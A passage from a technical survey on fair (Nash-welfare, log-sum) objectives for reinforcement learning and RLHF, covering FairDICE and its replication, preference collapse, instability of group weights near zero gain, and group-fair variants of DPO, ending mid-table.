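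FairDICE introduces a separate variable k_i for the expected return on objective i, requires it to equal the policy's actual return, and maximizes Σ_i log k_i minus the penalty. The multiplier on this requirement is μ_i = 1/k_i at the optimum, which is the group weight with d = 0. The dual minimizes over these multipliers and a value for each state. The method can be used with samples because it keeps the expectation outside the logarithm, whereas putting individual samples inside the logarithm would give a biased estimate. FairDICE needs only one more number per objective than OptiDICE, the single-objective method it extends.

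Suppose a developer solves the log-sum problem, records the optimal weights, and then maximizes the weighted sum of returns with those weights and the same penalty. In their main theoretical result, Kim and colleagues prove that both problems have the same unique solution. At the log-sum optimum, the derivative of log k_i is the weight μ_i, so the two problems have identical gradients there, and the log-sum optimum also satisfies the conditions for an optimum of the linear problem. The penalty makes the linear problem strictly concave, so it has no other solution.

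Without a penalty, the last step fails when actions tie, as A and B do in the running example. Kim and colleagues give a similar example with two actions worth (1, 4) and (3, 1). The log-sum optimum takes the first action 58.3% of the time, but with the weights computed at that optimum, both actions score 2.0, so any mix of them maximizes the weighted sum. When they add a penalty for departing from data in which the first action appears 70% of the time, the log-sum and weighted-sum problems have the same optimum, which takes the first action 66.1% of the time.

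A sweep over fixed group weights can find the log-sum policy when there is a KL penalty. The number of weight combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups, and so does the compute the sweep needs. FairDICE avoids the sweep by learning the weights.

Kim and colleagues first tested the method in a grid of four rooms, with a goal in each of the three rooms where the agent does not start, and treated each goal as a separate objective. The data were 300 trajectories from a policy that acted at random.

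| | Random policy | Utilitarian policy | FairDICE, log-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log returns | −16.10 | −17.33 | −10.77 |
| Total return | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Jain's fairness index | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.996 |

The utilitarian policy favoured the nearest goal. The log-sum policy reached all three goals almost equally often (Jain's index is 1 when returns are equal), and its total return was about 5% lower. Its sum of log returns was 6.56 higher, so the geometric mean of its three returns was about nine times as high.

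In a second test, on randomly generated environments, Kim and colleagues multiplied the learned weights by random factors and trained with the altered weights held fixed. The sum of logarithms was highest with the original weights and fell as the changes to them grew, as the theorem predicts.

In the FairDICE paper's experiments on six simulated robot tasks, the method also appeared to match or beat the best policies from a sweep over fixed weights and to work well across a wide range of β, but those results have not held up.

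### What the replication found

Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found a mistake in the public code for the robot tasks. The code should have multiplied each recorded action's learned weight by that action's log-probability. Because of mismatched array shapes, it multiplied every weight by every log-probability and summed the results. This gave all actions the same total weight, so the policy simply imitated the data. The original team confirmed that the same error affected the published experiments. The error also explains why β had seemed not to matter, since the learned weights did not affect the policy.

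With the error fixed, the method was very sensitive to β, and most values gave worse policies than plain imitation. A value near 0.1 often worked, but Adema and colleagues found no rule for choosing β that held across tasks. After tuning, the method performed about as well as imitation on most datasets and clearly better on one, which contained expert data for a running robot called HalfCheetah. Tuning also requires trying policies in the environment, which an offline method is supposed to avoid.

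The results for small discrete environments held up much better. Adema and colleagues could not reproduce the four-room results from the paper alone, but with the original code they reproduced them exactly. The code stored the policy as a table and used a convex solver, which proved essential for good performance. The theory has good support where an exact solver can reach the optimum, and much weaker support for neural networks. Language models are neural networks, and none of these experiments involved one.

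The replication also tested the corrected method in a new environment with 100 individuals, each counted as an objective. When it learned from random behaviour, the method performed almost as well as a hand-written fair policy. It also worked with negative rewards, because the logarithm applies to the expected return and only that has to be positive. This is useful for RLHF, where individual reward-model scores are often negative.

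Biased data caused more trouble because the penalty pulls the policy towards whatever imbalance the data contain. When 80% of the goal visits in the four-room data went to one goal, the log-sum policy was still much fairer than the utilitarian one, but Jain's index peaked at about 0.7 to 0.8 instead of 0.9. In the environment with 100 individuals, the method failed to learn a fair policy from biased data.

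### Preference collapse

A biased reference policy has the same effect in language-model training. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that KL-regularized RLHF can suppress minority preferences even when the reward model is perfect. Under the ordinary closed form, the odds of one response against another are

(odds under the reference policy) × exp(reward difference/β).

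If β = 1 and the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability, the trained model reproduces the split among annotators. When 70% of them prefer coffee to tea, it recommends coffee 70% of the time. But if the reference policy recommends coffee 1% of the time and tea 99%, the trained model recommends coffee only 2.3% of the time. A response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after training. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, and argue that replacing KL with another f-divergence does not help, because the reference probability still multiplies the result.

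They looked for such imbalances in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by sampling two responses to each prompt. The reference model's relative probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. Differences in length may explain this, since a longer response's probability is the product of more token probabilities. But these figures compare individual strings, and many strings can express the same opinion, so a low probability for one wording does not show that the model rarely expresses that opinion.

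Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy reward, which makes response probabilities proportional to exp(r). OPT-1.3B produced meaningless text when this reward was applied to every possible string. They therefore apply it only to responses that are likely enough under the reference policy, and keep a KL-style penalty for the rest. A measure of the distance between the model's pairwise choices and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

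Log-sum weights leave the reference probability in the formula, so they cannot remove the bias. They can offset it, because a group that the reference policy serves badly has a small gain and a large weight. Suppose the reference policy in the running example gives A 98% and B and C 1% each, which strongly favours group 1:

| Objective | A / B / C | Group 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 98% / 1% / 1% | 0.207 |
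| Sum of rewards, β = 1 | 98.4% / 0.9% / 0.7% | 0.205 |
| Sum of rewards, β = 0.1 | 99.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 0.201 |
| Log-sum, d = (0, 0), β = 1 | 95% / 2.4% / 2.5% | 0.217 |
| Log-sum, d = (0, 0), β = 0.1 | 62% / 35% / 3% | 0.318 |
| Log-sum, reference baseline, β = 0.1 | 97.3% / 2.7% / 0.0% | 0.208 |

The plain sum makes the imbalance worse at every β, because A has the largest total reward. The log-sum objective undoes much of the imbalance when the penalty is weak and the baseline is zero. If the baseline is instead the reference policy's utility, almost nothing changes for group 2. The bias then enters the objective twice, through π_ref and through the guarantee that group 1 keeps its initial advantage.

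The weights also help only groups that the developer has labelled, so they don't protect a minority within a group. A policy gradient can reinforce only responses that the policy samples. If the reference policy gives B a probability of one in a million, a batch of a thousand responses will almost never contain it, and without a sample no group weight can raise its probability directly.

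## When a group's gain is close to zero

Because the group weight is one over the gain, a gain of 0.5 gives a weight of 2, but a gain of 0.04 gives 25 and a gain of 0.001 gives 1,000. As a gain shrinks, one group can come to dominate the update, sampling noise can flip the sign of its weight, and the weights can oscillate instead of settling. If no policy gives every group a positive gain, the objective stops ranking policies at all. These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched. (The calculations below do not come from published work unless the text names a source.)

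### One group takes over the update

Suppose that group 1's disagreement point in the running example is 0 and group 2's is 0.4. At the uniform policy, the gains are 0.5 and 0.033, so the weights are 2 and 30. The combined rewards are 7.8 for A, 16 for B and 18.2 for C, which puts the responses in the same order as group 2 does. Group 1 ranks them in the opposite order, but its preferences have little effect on the combined rewards.

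The gradient is correct, but only for a very small step. With the update rule used earlier, which multiplies each probability by e raised to the combined reward, a single update gives 90% C and 10% B. Group 1's utility falls from 0.5 to 0.14. The update far overshoots the log-sum optimum for this baseline, which is 12.5% C and 87.5% B, and the next update brings C back down to 47%.

The logarithm bends sharply near zero, so ordinary steps become too large. If a group's gain drops from 0.04 to 0.02, the gradient predicts that the objective will fall by 0.5, but it falls by 0.69. If the gain drops to zero, the gradient predicts a fall of 1, but the objective goes to minus infinity.

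The same effect appears in the bound that Xu and colleagues proved for their α-fair method. They add a constant ν to each agent's value before applying the fairness function, and their bound's penalty includes a term proportional to 1/ν^(1+α). For the logarithm (α = 1), cutting ν from 0.1 to 0.01 makes that term 100 times as large, so the bound guarantees an improvement only for much smaller policy changes.

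Normalizing the advantages limits the size of the step but not its direction, which still comes almost entirely from one group.

### Noise can reverse the sign

A group might have a true gain of 0.04 and rewards with a standard deviation of 0.3 across responses. With 64 sampled responses, the standard error of its estimated utility is 0.3/√64 = 0.0375, nearly as large as the gain. If the errors are roughly normal, the estimated gain is negative in 14% of batches.

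When the estimate is negative, code that computes one over it produces a negative weight, and the update lowers the probability of the responses the group likes. An estimate of −0.005 gives a weight of −200, which has the wrong sign and is eight times the size of the correct weight. In another 7% of batches, the estimate lies between 0 and 0.01, so the weight has the right sign but exceeds 100. Over 20 independent batches, the chance of at least one negative weight is 95%.

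These figures hold when d_g is known. If d_g is the reference policy's utility and is estimated from another 64 independent responses, the share of negative estimates rises to 23%.

Averaging many such weights does not help. When a normally distributed estimate can fall on either side of zero, its reciprocal has no finite average, so a few extreme batches determine the result however many the developer collects. The earlier approximation for the bias of a reciprocal does not apply here because it assumed that the estimate stays well away from zero.

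Larger batches help, but they have to be very large. It takes about 305 responses to reduce the chance of a negative estimate to 1%, and 5,625 to estimate the gain with a standard error of 10% of its value. A group with a gain of 0.5 and the same spread of rewards needs only 36 responses for that precision, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gain.

### Weights that oscillate

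With a KL penalty, a developer can look for the optimum by fixing the weights, training the policy to convergence, recomputing the weights from the new utilities, and repeating. This procedure converged within a few rounds in the running example with β = 1 and d = (0, 0), but it does not always converge.

With one group and one prompt, the policy for weight w is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(w r(y)/β). Raising w shifts probability towards responses with higher rewards, and differentiating the expected reward gives

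dU/dw = Var(r)/β,

where the variance is over the policy's responses. The next weight is 1/(U(w) − d). Its derivative with respect to the current weight is

−(1/gain²) · Var(r)/β.

A small error in the weight is multiplied by this number in each round. Errors therefore shrink only if

Var(r)/(β · gain²) < 1.

Because of the minus sign, a weight that is too high leads to one that is too low. With many prompts, the variance is computed within each prompt and then averaged over prompts.

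For a gain of 0.04, a variance of 0.1 and β = 1, the ratio is 0.1/0.0016 = 62.5. A 1% error in the weight becomes an error of roughly 60% in the opposite direction after one round.

With several groups, the variance becomes the covariance matrix of their rewards, and the condition is that the spectral radius of

diag(w²) · Cov/β

is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue of a matrix, and diag(w²) has the squared group weights on its diagonal. At the optimum of the running example with β = 1 and d = (0, 0), the reward variances are 0.096 and 0.028, the covariance is −0.050, and the spectral radius is about 0.47. Errors therefore roughly halve in each round.

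This margin is not large. In the example, the alternation stops converging when β falls below about 0.37. At β = 0.1, it eventually switches between a policy that almost always gives A and one that gives 36% B and 64% C. The true optimum is 30% A, 69% B and 1% C, which is far from the average of those two policies. With the reference policy's utility as the baseline, the spectral radius is about 20 even at β = 1.

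A training loop that takes one small policy step between weight updates is safer, because the policy never moves all the way to the optimum for outdated weights. The condition matters more as a developer does more training on each set of weights.

### Groups that no policy can serve

If some group can't have a positive gain under any policy, or the groups can't all have one at once, the log-sum objective is undefined or minus infinity for every policy. It therefore can't be used to choose among policies, even when some groups could still gain.

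*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) describes such a case, loosely based on a ballot in Durham, North Carolina. The city can fund two of four projects. Slightly more than half of the voters want the school and the library, slightly fewer than half want the college and the museum, and a few voters want each of the other pairs. Whichever pair the city funds, some voters get nothing, so the product of utilities is always zero. Funding the school and the college still looks like a reasonable compromise, since it gives nearly everyone one project they want.

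A lottery over pairs would give every voter a positive expected utility. Language models sample their responses, so they can randomize in the same way when the baseline is low enough. A high baseline can rule this out, as in the earlier example where two halves of a population have opposite rankings and the baseline is the reference policy's utility. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a paper on assigning credit in RLHF, defines Nash bargaining to allow any outcome with u_i ≥ d_i, but in that example every such outcome leaves both halves with zero gain, where the logarithm is minus infinity.

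Treating each individual as a group makes the problem more likely. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents a person's preferences as a unit vector, and their utility for a response as the inner product of this vector with the response's vector. If people's preference vectors point in all directions, every response has negative utility for somebody.

### Floors and caps

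The most common remedy is a floor, which replaces log(gain) with log(gain + ε). The weight becomes 1/(gain + ε), which is at most 1/ε as long as the gain is not negative. This is equivalent to lowering every disagreement point by ε, so it changes the optimum and allows gains to be negative down to −ε.

A cap limits the weight directly, by setting

w_g = 1/max(gain, τ).

The order of operations matters because code that computes one over the gain and then takes the smaller of that and 1/τ still gives a negative weight when the gain is negative.

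A group's weight is the slope of the objective, so capping the weight at 1/τ is equivalent to extending the logarithm below τ as a straight line with slope 1/τ. The new function is finite for every gain and still concave. If every group's gain at the log-sum optimum is at least τ, the cap does not change the optimum, because the two objectives have the same gradient there.

Both remedies approach the utilitarian objective as their constants grow. In the running example, with the reference policy's utility as the baseline and no KL penalty, the exact optimum chooses A 11.1% of the time, giving the two groups gains of 0.044 and 0.033. The utilitarian optimum always chooses A.

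| ε or τ | Share of A with floor ε | Group 2's gain | Share of A with cap 1/τ | Group 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 0.033 | 11.1% | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 11.5% | 0.032 | 11.1% | 0.033 |
| 0.04 | 12.8% | 0.028 | 13.3% | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 15.3% | 0.021 | 33.3% | −0.033 |
| 0.3 | 23.6% | −0.004 | 100% | −0.233 |
| 1 | 52.8% | −0.092 | 100% | −0.233 |

A floor about as large as the gains reduces group 2's gain by around 15%, and a floor of 0.3 leaves the group worse off than without training. The cap is exact until τ reaches the smallest gain, 0.033. Above that, it soon does more damage than the floor, because all groups with gains below τ get the same weight.

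The floor has a much larger effect when one group's rewards are small throughout. Suppose one response is worth 1 to group 1 and nothing to group 2, while another is worth nothing to group 1 and 0.04 to group 2. With d = (0, 0) and no floor, the log-sum optimum gives each response half the time, because rescaling a group's rewards doesn't change the optimum. With a floor of ε, the share of group 1's response is 0.5 + 12ε, cut off at 1, which is 62% for ε = 0.01, 74% for ε = 0.02 and 98% for ε = 0.04. A developer might add a floor of 0.04 just for numerical safety and nearly remove group 2 from the compromise.

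Making the constant τ very small brings back the original problem. If a group's gain is negative under every policy, a cap gives that group a weight of 1/τ throughout training. At τ = 0.01, the weight is 100, compared with 2 for a group with a gain of 0.5. Training will then mostly reduce the losses of a group that can never reach its baseline.

Some floors have a purpose beyond numerical safety. Fain and colleagues add a constant to each utility because they want outcomes close to the core. An outcome is in the core if no coalition can find another outcome that its members would all prefer after multiplying its utilities by the coalition's share of the population. When the city must choose whole projects, maximizing the plain product can fail to get near the core. Maximizing the version with the added constant comes within 2 units of it for one broad class of constraints, where 1 unit is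 the most anyone can gain from a single project. In the Durham example, adding 1 to each utility gives an average logarithm of about 0.69 for the school and the college and about 0.55 for the school and the library, if we ignore the few voters outside the two main blocs. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

However, this argument applies to choices without randomization. Fain and colleagues show that when fractional allocations are possible, maximizing the plain product already gives a core outcome. The argument therefore does not justify adding a floor for a sampling policy.

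### Leaving some groups out, or reserving a share

Fair division has a standard rule for cases where the product of utilities is always zero. It first finds the largest set of people who can all have positive utility at once, then maximizes the product for that set. This works well when the policy can randomize, d = (0, 0), and no rewards are negative. Mixing policies that each serve one group gives all of those groups positive utility, so the rule leaves out only groups for whom every available response has zero reward.

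With a higher baseline, the rule can leave out people whom the policy could have helped. In the example of two opposed halves, the rule does not determine which half to choose, and the half left out loses all protection. If the developer had happened to split one half into two groups, the rule would choose that half, because it counts groups. The rule also depends on knowing whether each gain is positive, which a noisy estimate near zero doesn't show.

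Another approach sets aside some capacity for everyone before optimizing. In *Diversity-Fair Online Selection*, Hu, Li and Wu (2025) study a recruiter who must accept or reject candidates as they arrive and wants several skills or demographic groups represented. They build on an earlier method that allocates half of its budget evenly to whatever arrives and the other half where it adds most. For objectives that put more weight on the worst-off than the logarithm does, they instead add protection only for skills or groups below a set floor.

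A developer could do something similar by serving a fixed share of responses from a policy that each group finds acceptable. If 10% of responses are a group's favourites, and rewards are never negative, that group's utility cannot fall below 10% of its maximum. This keeps the weight finite without changing the logarithm, though it restricts the available policies. The weight is no longer guaranteed to stay finite if the baseline is higher than the utility the reserved share provides.

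### Remedies that keep the optimum

Running averages of the utilities reduce noise without changing the objective. With λ = 0.8, the standard error in the 64-response example falls from 0.0375 to 0.0125 once the average has settled, and the chance of a negative estimate falls from 14% to less than 0.1%. However, averaging introduces the lag described earlier, which is dangerous if the gain is falling towards zero.

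The same averaging also damps the alternation between weights and policy. With one group, the multiplier changes from −ρ to λ − (1 − λ)ρ, where ρ is the ratio Var(r)/(β · gain²). Errors shrink if

ρ < (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

At λ = 0.8, the limit is 9, which is too low for the example with the reference baseline. That example has a spectral radius of 20 and needs λ above about 0.905, while the case with a ratio of 62.5 needs λ above about 0.97. The same condition applies if the weight itself moves only a fraction 1 − λ of the way to its new value.

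Solving the dual avoids the oscillation, because the dual is a convex problem and a standard solver can check that each step lowers it. It also shows when the groups cannot all gain, because the dual then has no minimum and at least one weight keeps growing. With sampled data, a growing weight may also mean that the sample contains too few of the responses that would help a group.

The most direct way to reduce noise is to use a larger sample for the worst-off group. The developer can score a shared set of responses for all groups, then score extra responses with only the worst-off group's reward model and use them only to estimate that group's weight. This saves reward-model passes, but the extra responses still have to be generated. A larger sample also reduces only sampling error. If errors in the reward model shift the gain by 0.04, scoring a million responses will not remove that shift.

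### What published systems do

Xu and colleagues set ν to 0.1 in every fair run, in both games and for all three values of α. Their critics end in a softplus function, which keeps the estimated values positive, so the largest possible weight is 1/ν^α, or about 3 for α = 0.5, 10 for α = 1 and 32 for α = 1.5. Changing α therefore also changed the cap on the weights, and without runs at other values of ν, the experiments can't separate the two effects. At α = 1.5, Xu and colleagues did lower the KL limit on each policy update from 0.005 to 0.0005 for one of their two algorithms in CleanUp, a game where agents must clean a river so that apples grow.

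An earlier paper from the same research group, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), divides each agent's advantage by that agent's value, with no floor on the value. It assumes positive rewards, but in CleanUp an agent earns a reward only when it harvests an apple, so one that never harvests has a value of zero. Its weight is then infinite in theory and depends on the critic's errors in practice. One of the paper's two algorithms trained very noisily, with several steep drops in the number of apples. The paper attributes this to the well-known instability of the method that algorithm is based on. Division by small values could also have contributed, but the experiment does not test for it.

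Sensitivity to low values produced its best result with the other algorithm. With seven agents, the log-sum objective reached about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, while the utilitarian objective levelled off near 40. Only two agents learned to harvest under the utilitarian objective, whereas all seven harvested similar amounts under the log-sum objective. The paper suggests that the log-sum objective pushes agents to keep exploring when rewards are unequal. Large weights for badly served agents therefore helped overall performance as well as fairness here, but this is one small game with separate networks for each agent, so it is weak evidence about a single language model.

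In language-model training, the ε in TriAlign's objective is another floor of this kind.

### Is the sensitivity a fault?

A defender of the log-sum objective can argue that the large weights are intended, because the objective rewards proportional improvement and an increase of 0.01 raises a gain of 0.04 by a quarter. The weight also shrinks as the gain grows, halving when the gain doubles. On this view, a floor of 0.04 is a moral decision presented as a numerical one, because it treats the group as if it were twice as well off as it is.

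The logarithm is also less extreme than the max-min objective, and the recruitment problem gives some idea of how much this matters. Hu and colleagues compare a recruiter who doesn't know which candidates will arrive with one who does. With m dimensions to represent, the uninformed recruiter can guarantee at best a fraction of the informed recruiter's result that shrinks in proportion to 1/log m for the geometric mean and 1/√m for max-min.

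A group's low estimate can reflect noise rather than need. Suppose ten groups all have a true gain of 0.04, and their estimates are independent, with standard errors of 0.0375. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about −0.018 on average. Training will seem to have harmed that group, and any rule that favours low estimates will favour it, although it is no worse off than the other nine.

Aid programmes face the same difficulty. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) compares giving aid to the individuals with the lowest estimated welfare with giving it to whole areas or communities that are badly off on average. Its bound on the loss from individual targeting includes a term for people wrongly included or left out because of estimation errors. Targeting whole areas or communities does better under several conditions, including when individual welfare is hard to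 predict. By analogy, a developer with very noisy estimates for many small groups might do better to estimate some of their utilities jointly, though this would miss differences between those groups.

This reply concerns estimates, so it supports better measurement more than it supports a different objective. It makes sense to enlarge the sample, average over batches and damp the weights first, then add a cap only for the uncertainty that remains. The cap can depend on that uncertainty. If the threshold τ is twice the standard error, 64 responses give a τ of 0.075 and a maximum weight of about 13. With 5,625 responses, τ is 0.008, and a group with a true gain of 0.04 will almost always get its full weight of about 25.

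If the developer also accounts for errors in the reward models when setting such a cap, small groups would get higher thresholds and weaker protection, even when their need is real, because they usually supply fewer comparisons. It would be better to collect more preference data from these groups. But Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough only to find the average preference in a population, not how much people's utilities vary. Two comparisons per person are enough to find that variation, as is one comparison in which people also say whether their preference is strong. With only one ordinary comparison from each person, a developer cannot tell whether a group's modest average gain is widely shared or whether some members gain nothing.

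## Training directly on preference pairs

The methods so far need a reward model for each group and responses sampled from the policy during training. Many developers avoid both by using direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023), which trains the policy on recorded preference pairs with a classification loss. The log-sum objective does not fit directly into DPO, and the obvious way to combine several groups' DPO losses optimizes a different objective.

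The closest published methods are *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, the projection method of Xiong and Singh, and the constraints that *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) places on preference training. None of them gives a DPO loss that maximizes Nash welfare over groups, so the three constructions below are derivations that nobody has tested on a language model. The numbers for the running example are again illustrative calculations.

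### Where the derivation of DPO breaks

With a single reward function, the optimal policy under a KL penalty is π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, as in the earlier section on the penalty. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Let

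h_π = log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)),

where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the recorded choice then has probability σ(β h_π), and maximizing the likelihood of all the choices means minimizing

L(π) = −E[log σ(β h_π)].

This is the DPO loss. It contains no reward model, and the average runs over a fixed dataset.

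The same steps work for the log-sum objective up to the point where they use the preference data. Its optimal policy has the combined reward Σ_g w_g r_g in the exponent, so the shared policy's implicit reward should equal that sum, up to a constant for each prompt. But each annotator chooses according to their own group's reward. A comparison from group 2 is therefore evidence about r₂ alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula does not connect it to the shared policy's implicit reward.

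The weights are a second obstacle. Each group's weight depends on its utility, which is its average reward over responses from the current policy. DPO does not sample those responses or compute the average. The comparisons also determine only the differences between a group's rewards, so the average would have no fixed zero even if DPO did compute it.

### Adding the groups' losses

Minimizing Σ_g L_g, where L_g is the DPO loss on group g's preference pairs, fits one Bradley–Terry model to all groups' pooled choices. Each loss is an average of negative log probabilities of the recorded labels, so minimizing the sum maximizes a product of those probabilities, not a product of group utilities.

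In the running example, suppose that both groups compare every pair of responses equally often. They disagree about A and B, but averaged across the groups, they choose A over B 51.2% of the time. The pooled fit gives A the highest implicit reward, followed by B and then C. As β shrinks, the DPO policy therefore approaches always giving A, the utilitarian choice, while the log-sum policy with d = (0, 0) approaches giving A 21% of the time and B 79%.

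Pooled DPO does not always match the utilitarian objective either. The sigmoid flattens for large reward differences, so a very strong preference in one group can be outweighed by milder preferences in several others. In the example, the reward differences are too small for this to change the ranking.

### One implicit reward per group

The first construction keeps the groups' data apart until each group has its own reward function. The developer runs ordinary DPO once for each group, with coefficient β₀, and reads off

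r̂_g(x, y) = β₀ log(π_g(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

where π_g is the policy trained on group g's pairs. If the fit is exact, r̂_g equals r_g up to a constant for each prompt.

Using zero as the disagreement point fails here because the reference policy's expected implicit reward, −β₀ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_g), is negative unless π_g and π_ref are identical. With β₀ = 1, it is −0.053 for group 1 in the example and −0.014 for group 2, so both logarithms are undefined at the start of training. Using the reference policy's utility as the baseline makes both initial gains zero, and training can start by maximizing the smallest gain, as with explicit rewards.

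Once every gain is positive, the developer computes the group weights and trains the shared policy on pairs of responses with the loss

E[(β h_π − Σ_g w_g (r̂_g(x, y₁) − r̂_g(x, y₂)))²].

Here h_π compares y₁ with y₂, and neither response needs a label because the target comes from the implicit rewards. If enough pairs link all the responses to a prompt, the loss is zero exactly at the closed-form policy for those weights. The developer then samples from the new policy, updates the weights and repeats. When this process converges, the weights match the gains they produce, and the policy is the log-sum optimum with a KL penalty.

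Alternating between updating the weights and the policy may not converge, because the same procedure diverges with the reference baseline unless the weights are heavily damped. Solving the dual problem for the weights first, with the implicit rewards as scores, would avoid the alternation and require only one round of training on pairs. However, solving the dual problem can require a very large sample.

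Fitting a separate policy for each group is practical. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did so with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants of every background rated responses from the same pool of prompts about gender. The researchers then trained separate DPO models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models trained on feedback from liberal, White and female participants scored 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points better on emotional awareness or toxicity than their counterparts. The study aimed to compare these models rather than find a compromise between them.

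In their data, agreement on toxicity within each demographic group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A group's implicit reward r̂_g is thus an average over people who often disagree. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. Keeping individual votes also preserves the strength of a group's preference. If 60% of a group prefers one response, the fitted reward difference should be about 0.4, but a majority vote treats the preference as unanimous and pushes the difference towards infinity.

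Xiong and Singh describe a similar loop in the version of their projection method that works without reward models. It fits one policy π_i per objective to comparisons on that objective and combines these policies in the weighted product described earlier. To choose the next weights, it estimates each objective's net value without a reward model:

V_i = C − β E_base[log(π_i/π_ref)] + β E_π[log(π_i/π)].

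The last term is an average over the shared policy's own responses, so this method also needs fresh samples. The constant C reflects an assumption that every objective has the same expected reward under some known base policy. If the objectives are groups and the base is the reference policy, this means assuming that all groups are equally well off before training. A large C, like any large offset, pushes the compromise towards the plain sum.

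The method's target set contains every vector of net values whose power average is at least c. Xiong and Singh allow any power p ≤ 1, but their formula contains 1/p, so it does not apply as written to the logarithmic case, p = 0. This looks easy to fix, because defining the set with a geometric mean keeps it convex, and their guarantee for fixed datasets does not depend on p. Their guarantees for data collected during training do contain 1/p and become useless as p approaches zero. That factor comes from having to learn how much each objective matters, so it should drop out if the developer sets those weights.

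The level c needs more care. If c is the highest value that any policy can reach, the method finds the policy with the best power average. If c is far out of reach, the method settles for the policy closest to the target set, and with a geometric mean and equal weights that is approximately the policy with the largest plain sum. In the running example without a KL penalty, a developer who set c much too high would get A every time. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

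The experiments did not test the version without reward models. They combined policies trained from Llama-2-7B with PPO on separate reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, with p = 0.5 or minus infinity. At p = 0.5, the projection method came closer to the target set than three alternatives in nine of ten settings. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, for example, its distance was 0.015, against 0.078 for averaging the models' parameters and 0.103 for a fixed product of policies. The comparison favours the projection method because the method minimizes this distance.

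The third alternative applied the power average to the scores of each response and replaced negative scores with zero. It did much worse, with a distance of 1.314 in the same setting. Xiong and Singh suspect that the gradient vanishes wherever a score has been replaced with zero. A developer who tried to make implicit rewards positive this way would have the same problem.

### Win rates against the reference policy

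The second construction replaces the reward by something that annotators reveal directly. Let V_g(π) be the probability that a member of group g prefers a response from π to one from π_ref. The reference policy has a win rate of exactly one half against itself, so one half is the natural disagreement point, and the objective becomes

maximize over π: Σ_g log(V_g(π) − 1/2).

A win rate depends only on comparisons, so it involves no unknown constants. The objective is still concave in the response probabilities because V_g is linear in them. Every gain starts at zero, as with the implicit rewards.

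The win rate normally requires fresh samples, which people or a preference model must then compare with the reference policy's responses. There is one case in which the recorded pairs are enough. Suppose that both responses in every pair are independent samples from π_ref, and write q(x, y) = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) for the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. Reweighting the recorded responses by q makes them stand in for samples from π, and since either response in a pair can play that part, the gain simplifies to

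V_g(π) − 1/2 = ¼ E[q(x, y_w) − q(x, y_l)],

with the average over group g's pairs. Substituting this into the objective gives a loss that uses preference pairs and nothing else, which is as close to DPO as the log-sum form seems to get.

The estimate is very noisy. At a policy of 11% A and 89% B, group 1's gain in win rate is only 0.011, and estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes about 150,000 pairs from that group. With a preference model that supplied exact win probabilities, it would take about 800 responses sampled from the policy. Longer responses add more noise because q is a product over tokens and can vary by many orders of magnitude. A developer would have to cap q, which biases the gain.

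The win-rate optimum also differs slightly from the log-sum optimum for rewards. When reward differences are small, the two nearly coincide because the sigmoid is almost a straight line. In the running example, both give 11% A without a KL penalty. Multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the log-sum optimum with the reference baseline at 11% A but moves the win-rate optimum to 9.6% A.

The difference becomes fundamental when annotators are perfectly consistent. Group 1 always ranks A over B over C, and group 2 always ranks them in reverse. B beats one alternative and loses to the other in both groups, so its win rate is one half for each, and any policy that raises one group's win rate lowers the other's by the same amount. The objective therefore has no solution. B is a good compromise because group 2 likes it almost as much as C, but the win rate reflects this only if annotators sometimes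 choose B over C and sometimes C over B.

### Weighting the groups' losses

The last construction is the easiest to run. It keeps the separate DPO losses and maximizes

Σ_g log(c − L_g(π)),

for some constant c. By the chain rule, this multiplies the gradient of each group's loss by 1/(c − L_g), so a group whose choices the policy predicts badly gets more weight. It needs no reward model and no fresh samples.

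A natural value for c is log 2, or about 0.693, which is the loss of the untrained policy because it gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The gain c − L_g is then the policy's improvement over random guessing. It is zero at the start of training and can turn negative. A larger c keeps the gain positive for a while, but a very large c makes the weights almost equal, so the method becomes nearly the same as pooled DPO.

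A more serious problem is that the loss measures how well the policy predicts a group's choices, and some groups are harder to predict than others. If one group prefers the better response in 88% of its comparisons and another does so in 73%, even a policy whose implicit reward matched both groups perfectly would have losses of 0.365 and 0.582. With c = log 2, the gains are 0.328 and 0.111, so the less consistent group gets about three times the weight of the other, even though the policy could not fit either group any better.

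Here are the results for the running example at β = 0.1, with the reference policy's utility, one half and log 2 as the respective baselines:

| Objective | A / B / C | Group 1 / group 2 utility |
|---|---|---|
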